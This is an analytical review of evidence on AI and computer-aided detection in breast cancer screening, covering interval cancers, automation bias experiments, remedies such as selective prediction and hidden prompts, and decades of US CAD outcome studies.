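Before arbitration, the two human readers together had a sensitivity of 100% for cancers found at the original screen, because a cancer was in this group only if at least one of them had recalled the woman.

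Follow-up also showed that the arbitrators had dismissed recalls of women who had cancer. The AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the women with interval cancers before arbitration, but only 8.8% were still flagged afterwards. Without follow-up, the dismissed recalls would have been counted as false alarms. However, some of them were right only by chance. Among 84 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed, the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly in 36.

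The overall figure of about 50% understates readers' performance because it counts cancers they could not have seen. Some grow between screens, and others are invisible on the earlier image. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images for 46 interval cancers and classified 41% as true negatives. Including such cancers lowers sensitivity in both arms, so it doesn't necessarily favour either.

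Researchers who have two comparable groups can avoid the uncertain denominator by counting interval cancers per thousand women screened. A lower rate with the software suggests that it led to earlier diagnosis of some cancers that would otherwise have been found after symptoms appeared. Finding the 100 extra cancers in Levman's example would not lower this rate, because they would otherwise have been found at a later screen. The rate also depends on what other tests women have. Of the 18 interval cancers in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, nine were found by extra MRI scans for women at high risk.

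Interval cancers are rare and take a long time to collect. Researchers must wait until the next screen, usually two or three years later in European programmes, and confirming that a woman was healthy can take longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted a woman as healthy only after two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. Its Norwegian data contained 208 interval cancers in 129,385 examinations, or 1.6 per thousand.

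At that rate, a study the size of GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation of AI in routine screening, would have about 18 interval cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, among GEMINI's 10,889 women, routine screening found 106 cancers and 11 more were found with AI support. These counts can show extra detections within months, but they exclude cancers that both the readers and the AI missed.

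A trial would need roughly 220,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall from 1.6 interval cancers per thousand. Ruling out a substantial rise takes fewer women, and a large Swedish randomised trial took this approach.

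## Experiments with wrong, missing and ignored prompts

Most reader studies don't select cases for the tool's errors, so they contain few cases in which it could mislead a reader. Experimenters can instead include many of the tool's real errors, or invent errors and present them as its output. These experiments measure how readers respond when a tool fails, but not how often it fails in practice.

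Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, the reader overlooks or passes a cancer that the tool didn't mark. In a commission error, the reader gives up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Readers can also trust a tool too little and dismiss a correct prompt.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The British trial with 50 readers included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. To study such misses more closely, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. Half were cancers, and the software had correctly marked only 10 of those 30. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with prompts, and nobody told them that the software would perform much worse than before.

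They recalled 52% of the women with cancer. To test whether the cases were simply very hard, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge them without software. Those readers recalled 68%.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 21% | 46% |
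| Healthy, false prompts | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no prompts | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. After the researchers set aside six of these, readers still recalled only 33% of the unprompted cancers with the software, compared with 54% without it.

The prompts may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with software also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer women with correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall women in general. In the two-bell-curve model, the unaided readers would have recalled about 60% of the cancers if they had recalled as few healthy women as the readers with software did. Greater reluctance would therefore explain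 about half of the 16-point gap, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap was so much wider for cancers without prompts than for correctly marked ones.

Some readers hadn't noticed how poorly the software was doing. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five found the prompts more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

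Drew and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect in one of two experiments with untrained observers, who searched for targets hidden in visual noise while a camera tracked their eyes. In the first, observers missed more of the targets that a detection tool had left unmarked than of equivalent targets in searches without the tool. In the second, the difference was not statistically significant.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested the same readers with and without current AI software, rather than comparing different readers. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, which is the rise in misses mentioned earlier.

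However, everyone read the cases without AI first, so a general change between the sessions would look like an effect of the software. Such a change may have occurred, because median specificity on 14 healthy cases with false prompts rose from 21% to 39%, which means that readers recalled fewer of these women too. Recalls fell by 18 percentage points for the healthy women and by 32 points for the women whose cancers the AI had missed. A higher threshold for recalling anyone may therefore explain part of the lost sensitivity, but probably not all of it.

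### Searching less or judging differently

A missing prompt could make readers stop searching sooner, or make them dismiss an abnormality that they have seen.

Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eye movements. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, or about 13 instead of 14 in a 30-second reading. This small change in searching seems unlikely to explain why the miss rate doubled, although an average can't show whether the lost fixation would have landed on the cancer. The readers' judgement probably changed too.

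*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers some direct evidence that prompts can change judgement. In one of its experiments, participants more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the tool had placed an incorrect mark. The same laboratory found this in some of its other experiments but not all.

Readers can also search less of an image and still do better overall. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI, and their reading time didn't clearly change. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This makes sense if the AI flags most cancers, but it could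 still lead radiologists to overlook some of the cancers the AI misses.

On chest X-rays, prompts seemed to have the opposite effect on searching. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 images with and without boxes drawn around possible lung lesions. On images with a correct box, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they read for 4.9 seconds longer and looked at about 10% more of the lungs. They read with boxes in the first session and without them in the second, so they may have been slower with boxes partly because the task was new.

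The three radiologists also responded very differently when a box was missing. One found eight of 12 unmarked lesions when no boxes were displayed, but only two of the same 12 when boxes were displayed. The other two found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with boxes. The first radiologist's sensitivity on marked lesions rose from 82% to 99% with boxes, which offset the loss on unmarked ones. That radiologist's overall sensitivity was 79% without boxes and 81% with them, so an ordinary reader study would have shown almost no change.

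### Wrong suggestions

Some tools suggest an answer rather than prompting the clinician to check a particular place. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when that answer is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

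| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Correct ratings over all 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may reflect both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. The study can't separate the two because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't measure how the radiologists performed without AI. If the least experienced would have rated 50% of the cases correctly alone, right suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones removed about 30. If that figure were 70%, the gain would be about 10 points and the loss about 50.

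The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that the same radiologists trusted the tool both too much and too little. The suggestions were right in 70% of cases, so a radiologist who followed every one would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored below that because they often followed wrong suggestions and did not follow about a fifth of the right ones.

To isolate the harm from wrong advice, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. This figure is much less alarming than those from Dratsch and colleagues, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed and only Dratsch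 and colleagues planted a fixed share of wrong suggestions.

In an Italian experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind its suggestion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that, to plant errors, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. Without heatmaps, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the cases with deliberately discordant advice, according to a summary by Human-AI Coevolution. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

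Clinicians may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as bad advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians inaccurate advice labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert. The advice made clinicians less accurate under both labels. A second human reader whose opinion is visible may therefore cause some of the same errors as software.

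### True prompts that readers dismiss

Readers don't always act on a prompt, even when it correctly marks a cancer. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers using software failed to recall 19% of the correctly marked cancers. In the larger British trial, the figure was 12.4%. Unaided readers missed some of the same cancers, so these figures don't measure how many misses the prompts corrected.

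Clinicians also dismissed correct warnings in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer.

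For every 1,000 women whom only one radiologist had flagged, the programme therefore found about five cancers. For every 1,000 whom only the AI had flagged, it found about ten, although it recalled a third as many women. In both groups, only one of the three readers had flagged the woman, so the number of flags doesn't explain the difference in recall. The radiologists seem to have demanded stronger evidence before recalling a woman flagged by the AI than one flagged by a radiologist.

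This doesn't prove that they dismissed too many, because they may have recalled exactly those women in whom the AI had found something real, leaving few cancers among the rest. Follow-up for interval cancers can show whether they did. In the British study by Warren and colleagues, follow-up revealed cancers among the AI recalls that arbitrators had dismissed, although the software had often marked the wrong place.

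### Who gains from the tool

If junior readers rely on software more, they might benefit more when it is good. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using 140 radiologists, 324 chest X-ray cases and 15 types of finding. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability.

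The effect of AI varied between radiologists. It reduced the average error by about 0.47 points for the half who benefited more, and increased it by about 0.36 points for the other half. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging nor previous use of AI predicted which half a radiologist would be in.

Radiologists' skill at reading without AI didn't reliably predict how much they benefited from AI either. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of additional benefit. But a radiologist who misjudges several unaided cases through bad luck looks weak, and will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without AI. This analysis would credit the AI with that improvement. When the researchers used separate cases to measure skill and benefit, the relationship was no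 longer significant.

The AI's accuracy did matter. Radiologists improved more when its estimate was close to the reference, and inaccurate estimates made their performance worse overall.

Other reviews do link experience to how much readers gain from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, though many of its subgroups contained only one reader. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* also reports the largest gains among less experienced readers. The chance improvement described above can't easily explain these results, because a reader's years of experience don't depend on luck in the test. But the fracture studies included trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists, whereas everyone in the study by Yu and colleagues was a radiologist.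 Experience may matter when some readers can already do the task and others are still learning it, but much less among specialists.

Experience could also protect against wrong advice without affecting the average benefit. Experienced radiologists may lose less when the AI is wrong but also gain less when it's right, because they would have found more of the disease themselves. The two differences could roughly cancel out.

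### Why readers trust the same tool too much and too little

The experiments seem to contradict one another, with readers ignoring correct prompts in some and abandoning correct judgements in others. Much of the difference comes from the type of case. As explained earlier, radiologists have good reason in screening to discount prompts and to trust their absence. But when a woman has cancer, discounting prompts is a mistake if the tool marks the cancer, and trusting their absence is a mistake if it doesn't.

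With AI, the readers tested by Taib and colleagues did better on cases with false prompts than they had without it, but much worse on cancers that the AI had missed. The software's display may have contributed, because it gave each prompt a suspicion score from 10 to 100, and a low score could reassure a reader about a marked place. AuntMinnie describes one healthy woman whose mammogram had three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it.

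Readers may agree more often with a tool that gives a complete answer than with one that only marks a location. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could copy a suggested category, while a reader who sees a prompt still has to decide what the marked spot is. Explanations can make an answer more persuasive. In a ten-reader study reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better explanations from language models led readers to accept more correct advice, but could also lead them to rely on incorrect advice.

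Individual readers also differ, as the three radiologists who read the chest X-rays did. An average close to zero may combine one reader who follows the tool in almost every case with others who use it sparingly. To reduce automation bias, a clinic would need to know which kind of reader it has, and years of experience are at best a rough guide.

### From planted errors to a clinic

Experimenters include far more errors than most clinics would tolerate, and they obtain them in different ways.

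| Experiment | Source of the errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Cancers that the software had really missed | 20 of 30 cancers |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers that the software had really missed | 14 of 40 cancers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented suggestions | 12 of 40 cases |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Boxes deliberately left out | 24 of 120 lesions |

The share of cancers that the AI misses strongly affects the overall result. Taib and colleagues found that readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on those cancers. Suppose the drop is always that large. In their test set, where the AI missed 35% of cancers, that drop alone would lower total sensitivity by about 11 points. If the AI missed 10% of cancers in a clinic, the loss would be about 3 points. By the break-even condition, true prompts would need to cut the miss rate on marked cancers by only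 about 3.6 points to offset it.

But readers may trust the tool more in a clinic, where they rarely see it fail. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist sees one of these misses in 2,000 examinations, and may not learn of the mistake for a year or more. The effect per missed cancer could therefore be larger than in an experiment, even though the total effect is smaller.

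Invented errors can also exaggerate the harm from missing prompts. Software tends to miss cancers that are also hard for people to find, so a reader might have missed many of them anyway. If an experimenter removes the prompt from an obvious lesion, the reader may miss a cancer they would otherwise have found. Tests that use the software's own misses give a better idea of the harm in practice.

Untrained observers are useful for studying how a mark draws attention away from the rest of an image, because researchers can recruit many of them and control every detail of the experiment. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) used mammogram images with rare targets and found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass when it fell outside the area that the tool had marked. The effect may differ in size for radiologists, who have practised systematic search for years, but the studies of screening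 readers suggest that training doesn't remove it.

Working conditions could make errors worse. In Aubreville's experiment, experts' performance declined more under time pressure when they relied on the AI, although time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often. None of these experiments followed readers over months of routine use, so they can't show whether readers gradually lose skill.

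### Tools that stay silent when unsure, and other remedies

One way to reduce the harm from wrong advice is for the tool to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Developers usually test this by simulation, assuming that when advice is withheld, clinicians will decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure.

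Each clinician read nine case descriptions and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all of the AI's predictions or to have the ones likely to be wrong replaced with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it.

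| Measure | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding predictions prevented nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment, but it didn't reduce the number of patients who missed out on treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had first ticked a box confirming that it was not evidence either way. The false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such tools, and 2 points higher among those who had. The researchers didn't test that difference for significance, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

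A real tool would probably do less well. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. Software in a clinic would have to use its own uncertainty estimates instead, so it would sometimes show wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

In mammography, a missing prompt can mean either that the software found nothing or that it couldn't tell. Software could reduce this ambiguity by reporting how reliable each reading is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a tool, presented in December 2026, that tells radiologists how far they can rely on its reading of a mammogram. The tool had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, more than 99% of negative results would be correct even if the tool called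 every woman healthy, so the test cases must have included a far higher proportion of cancers. The figures don't show how radiologists react when the tool reports that its reading is unreliable.

Explanations have given mixed results. In the Italian experiment, heatmaps roughly halved automation bias, to about 17%. But the radiologists saw the heatmaps only after reading the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement. In another study, described by RSNA, explanations tied to specific parts of an image made doctors trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly whether it was right or wrong.

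A cheaper option is to hide the prompts until the reader has finished. A small study reported in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* supports this, and Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too* advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's. Hiding the prompts should help most when readers would otherwise cut their search short. It may help less with judgement, since readers can still change their minds once the prompts appear. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films in the normal way first, and those readers still recalled far fewer of the cancers the software had not marked than the unaided group did. However, nothing forced them to finish before looking at the prompts.

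Developers could also set the software to mark more cancers, since readers seem better at dismissing false prompts than at finding unmarked disease. Taib and colleagues recommend prioritizing fewer missed cancers, but without adding prompts. Their readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Lowering the software's threshold would add prompts, so meeting both aims requires software that better distinguishes cancer from healthy tissue. Even then, readers would have more reason to trust an unmarked mammogram and might search it less carefully.

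## Mammography detection software in routine US practice

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms has been in routine use longer than any other second-reader tool. US clinics began using it in 1998, and researchers have since compared more than two million readings with and without it. The software in those comparisons predates deep learning, the technique behind current AI products, so the results don't predict how well a product sold in 2026 will work. They are still useful because they show what happened after a tool with good test results spread across the country.

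### How payment spread the software

In 2001, three years after the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress voted that year to require Medicare to pay for CAD, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms for women on Medicare. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, later put the figure for all US mammograms at over 90%.

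Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, quotes Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center on several reasons for the software's use. Manufacturers built it into digital mammography machines, and Medicare paid $16.50 for each use in 2008. The software's marks also reassured radiologists and could help them defend against a malpractice suit. These incentives applied whether or not the software found more cancers. By 2015, Medicare was paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers over $20, for a national total of more than $400 million a year.

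The rapid spread also made the software harder to evaluate, because every year left researchers with fewer unaided readings for comparison.

### Recording decisions before and after the prompts

The early clinical studies used the sequential design on real patients. At a breast centre in Plano, Texas, two radiologists screened 12,860 women over a year, recording a decision for each woman before and after seeing the prompts. Freer and Ulissey reported in 2001 that the prompts increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

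AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reports that radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and eight more after seeing the software's marks. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks per woman, or about 36,000 in all, roughly 4,500 for each extra cancer. The radiologists recalled about 150 more women because of the marks, or 19 for each extra cancer. Their unaided recalls had found one cancer for every 20 women, so the extra recalls found cancer at about the same rate.

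Each woman serves as her own control, so differences between patients or clinics can't explain the result. But as in any sequential study, the radiologists may have flagged less in the unaided reading than they normally would. When Freer presented the results, Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, suggested that the radiologists might have overlooked specks of calcium because they knew the software was good at finding them. Freer had credited much of the gain to those findings. If the radiologists would normally have found four of the eight extra cancers themselves, the gain would fall from 19.5% to about 9%.

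*Blinded Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection with Human Second Reading in Screening Mammography* (Georgian-Smith, Moore and colleagues, 2007) reported a less favourable result. One radiologist read each of 6,381 mammograms and then reread it with CAD. A second radiologist, who knew the first one's findings but not the software's, looked for anything the first had missed. The first radiologist found 13 cancers without CAD and no more with it, while the second found two additional cancers.

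The software had marked both of those cancers, but the first radiologist had dismissed the marks. A colleague who reports an abnormality has already judged it suspicious, whereas a software mark must still be judged by the radiologist, who may have just passed over the same spot. But the study is too small to show that a colleague is better. If CAD raised detection by 10%, a clinic with 13 cancers would find about one extra on average, and roughly a quarter of the time it would find no extra cancers by chance.

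Other sequential studies were also modest in size. Morton, Whaley and colleagues, in *Screening mammograms*, followed the same procedure for 21,349 examinations. Nishikawa combined seven such studies and found that CAD increased cancer detection by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%, according to AuntMinnie (2011). Nishikawa acknowledged that undercalling could inflate the gain in detection. But radiologists might also read unusually carefully in a study, to keep mistakes caught by the software out of print. The published studies don't show which tendency was stronger.

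### Comparing periods and facilities

Before-and-after studies compare a clinic's results before and after it installed CAD. They avoid the problem of an artificial first reading because the control readings come from radiologists who expected no prompts. However, the two periods involve different women, and anything else that changed between them can affect the comparison.

HealthDay's *Computers No Better at Detecting Breast Cancer* describes such a study at Magee-Women's Hospital in Pittsburgh, a busy academic centre. Its 24 radiologists read 56,432 mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. Recall rates were almost identical, at 11.39% and 11.40%. Detection rose from 3.49 to 3.55 cancers per thousand examinations, an increase of 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 11% to a rise of 19%, so the result is compatible with the 9.3% gain in the pooled sequential studies. Radiologists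 at a specialist centre may also have had less to gain from CAD. Among the seven who read the most mammograms, detection fell slightly with CAD, but this fall, like the overall rise, could be due to chance.

In 2007, researchers working with the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US network that links mammography records to cancer registries, published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time. The researchers used the registries to count cancers diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram, which let them estimate sensitivity.

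| Measure | Seven adopters, before CAD | Seven adopters, with CAD | 36 facilities that never used CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 examinations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.70 |
| Women with cancer in the analysis | 438 | 156 | 1,757 |

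The drop in specificity and the 19.7% rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. Sensitivity with CAD was estimated from only 156 cancers, and its confidence interval ran from 77.3% to 89.4%. The researchers calculated that facilities would recall about 157 more women, and perform biopsies on 15 of them, for each extra cancer found. In the Texas study, there were about 19 more recalls for each extra cancer.

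The whole change at the seven adopters could have come from radiologists being more willing to recall women. In the two-bell-curve model used earlier, the peaks for women with and without cancer are 2.15 standard deviations apart before CAD and 2.13 with it. If the radiologists had recalled as many healthy women without CAD as they did with it, their sensitivity would have been about 84%, the same as the sensitivity observed with CAD.

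The researchers also reported a significantly smaller ROC area with CAD, 0.871 compared with 0.919 without it. The comparison covers all 43 facilities, so most of the unaided readings come from clinics that never bought the software. The researchers adjusted for the women's age and breast density and the radiologists' experience, but not for differences they hadn't measured. The before-and-after figures are much weaker evidence that CAD made radiologists worse at recognising cancer.

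The recall rate at facilities that adopted CAD rose more than a return to typical performance would explain. It began below the rate at facilities without CAD, so some increase might have happened anyway. But it rose well past that rate, while the adopters' patients and radiologists stayed much the same.

### More facilities, then digital images

*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), a later study by the same group, examined more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 1998 to 2006 at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. It included 1,013 women with cancer whose mammograms radiologists had read at facilities using CAD, more than six times as many as the group's earlier study.

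False alarms increased much less than in the 2007 study. At facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, as NEJM Clinician reports. The larger drop in specificity in the 2007 study may therefore have been partly due to its seven facilities or to the early months of use. CAD still did not significantly improve sensitivity, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.06 (a value above 1 favours CAD), according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011).

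Critics could reasonably object to the use of film in both studies, because clinics had to scan each film before the software could analyse it, and scanning can degrade the image. A third consortium study, published in 2015, avoided this problem by using only digital mammograms. It compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
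|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% (83.6 to 86.9) | 87.3% (84.5 to 89.7) |
| Specificity | 91.6% (91.0 to 92.2) | 91.4% (90.6 to 92.0) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 examinations | 0.76 | 0.62 |

None of these differences was significant. The result agrees with the reader study by Cole and colleagues, which found no significant effect on digital mammograms. But the women in the two groups differed. About 83% of the examinations with CAD were of non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those without it. Women whose mammograms were read with CAD also tended to have had a previous mammogram more recently, which lowers measured sensitivity because any cancer has had less time to grow.

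Sensitivity was 2.2 percentage points higher without the software than with it. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the difference at about 1.5 points if the women with cancer in both groups had waited equally long between mammograms. The researchers adjusted for time since the last mammogram, age, ethnicity, year and registry, and found an odds ratio for sensitivity of 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10). That interval is compatible with either a modest benefit or a substantial loss from using the software.

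### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Facilities with CAD may have employed different radiologists from those without it. The researchers therefore separately analysed the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. This analysis compares each radiologist's detections and misses with CAD only to that same radiologist's results without it, then combines the comparisons. Consistent differences in skill between radiologists therefore can't create a difference between the two conditions.

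The 107 radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). From a sensitivity of 89.6%, that interval corresponds to a loss of between less than half a percentage point and 18 points. A higher threshold for recall explains little of the difference, because specificity was only about one point higher with CAD. In the two-bell-curve model, raising specificity by that much would lower sensitivity by only about one point.

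The comparison is weak because most of these radiologists read few mammograms without CAD. The median radiologist used CAD for 93% of examinations. The 107 radiologists read an average of about 3,600 mammograms each, so one with that total and the median share would have read about 250 without CAD. At the study's cancer rate, about one of those would be from a woman with cancer. Detecting or missing a single cancer is very little evidence of a radiologist's unaided ability, and a radiologist whose unaided readings included no women with cancer adds nothing to the comparison.

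The 107 radiologists' unaided readings would have included roughly 225 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about two dozen. The estimate depends heavily on those misses. The unaided readings also weren't a random sample of each radiologist's work. Some may have come from a different clinic, with different patients and colleagues, or from the months before a clinic installed the software. Comparing the same radiologist's readings with and without the software doesn't adjust for these differences.

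The researchers advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis. A real loss is still plausible because the experiments with unmarked cancers found the same pattern under more controlled conditions. The registries did not record which cancers the software had marked, so their data can't show whether the misses were concentrated among the unmarked ones.

### Learning to use the software

Defenders of CAD argued that radiologists in the 2007 study had too little practice with it. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports that they had read an average of 821 mammograms with CAD, compared with 13,201 in a study by Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina. Each number is the study's total aided readings divided by its number of radiologists, so it doesn't measure how much experience they had at the start.

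If radiologists needed time to learn CAD, results should be better when early readings are excluded. The 2007 researchers excluded the first three months at each facility, and specificity still fell. Three months may be too short, but the 2015 researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no differences in any measure. Those radiologists averaged about 2,600 aided readings during the study. Radiologists may still need 10,000 or more, but software that takes that long to learn would help few of the doctors who buy it.

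### The favourable study from Charlotte

Gromet's 2008 study was a direct reply to the 2007 findings. Charlotte Radiology had two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, then changed to one radiologist with CAD. The same nine radiologists worked in both periods, which removes much of the confounding between facilities. The last column below is calculated from the detection rate and sensitivity that Yee reports.

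| Reading | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Cancers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 0.94 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 0.61 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 0.45 |

Sensitivity was 9 percentage points higher with CAD than for the first reader alone, although detection rose by only 2%, because the number of known misses halved. However, misses were identified differently in the two periods. During double reading, the second radiologist found 0.34 cancers per thousand that the first had missed, and each counted as a miss for the first reader. During single reading with CAD, there was no second radiologist to find such cancers, so they counted as misses only if doctors diagnosed them during follow-up.

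If none of the cancers found by the second reader would otherwise have come to light in time, a fair figure for the first reader would be about 87% instead of 81.4%, and the gain from CAD would be about 3 points. On this evidence, the true gain is probably between 3 and 9 points, before allowing for any change in the women screened. First readers may also have been less careful because a colleague would read after them, which would make ordinary single reading look worse than it is.

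Compared with both readers together, one radiologist with CAD recalled fewer women and had fewer known misses, but also found fewer cancers. About 68 cancers were missed in one period and 53 in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Charlotte therefore gives reasonable support for CAD where the practical alternative is one experienced radiologist, but its control was double reading, which isn't the usual American practice. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, an English randomised trial, also used double reading as its control.

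### Why detection rates may stop rising

Nishikawa raised a more fundamental objection, that software can succeed without increasing the number of cancers a clinic finds each year. Suppose 100 cancers become detectable in a population every year. Radiologists find 80 at that year's screen and the other 20 at the next. CAD then halves the number they miss, from 20 to 10.

| Year | Found from last year's misses | Found among new cancers | Total found | Left until next year |
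|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CAD | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 20 | 90 | 110 | 10 |
| Every later year | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 |

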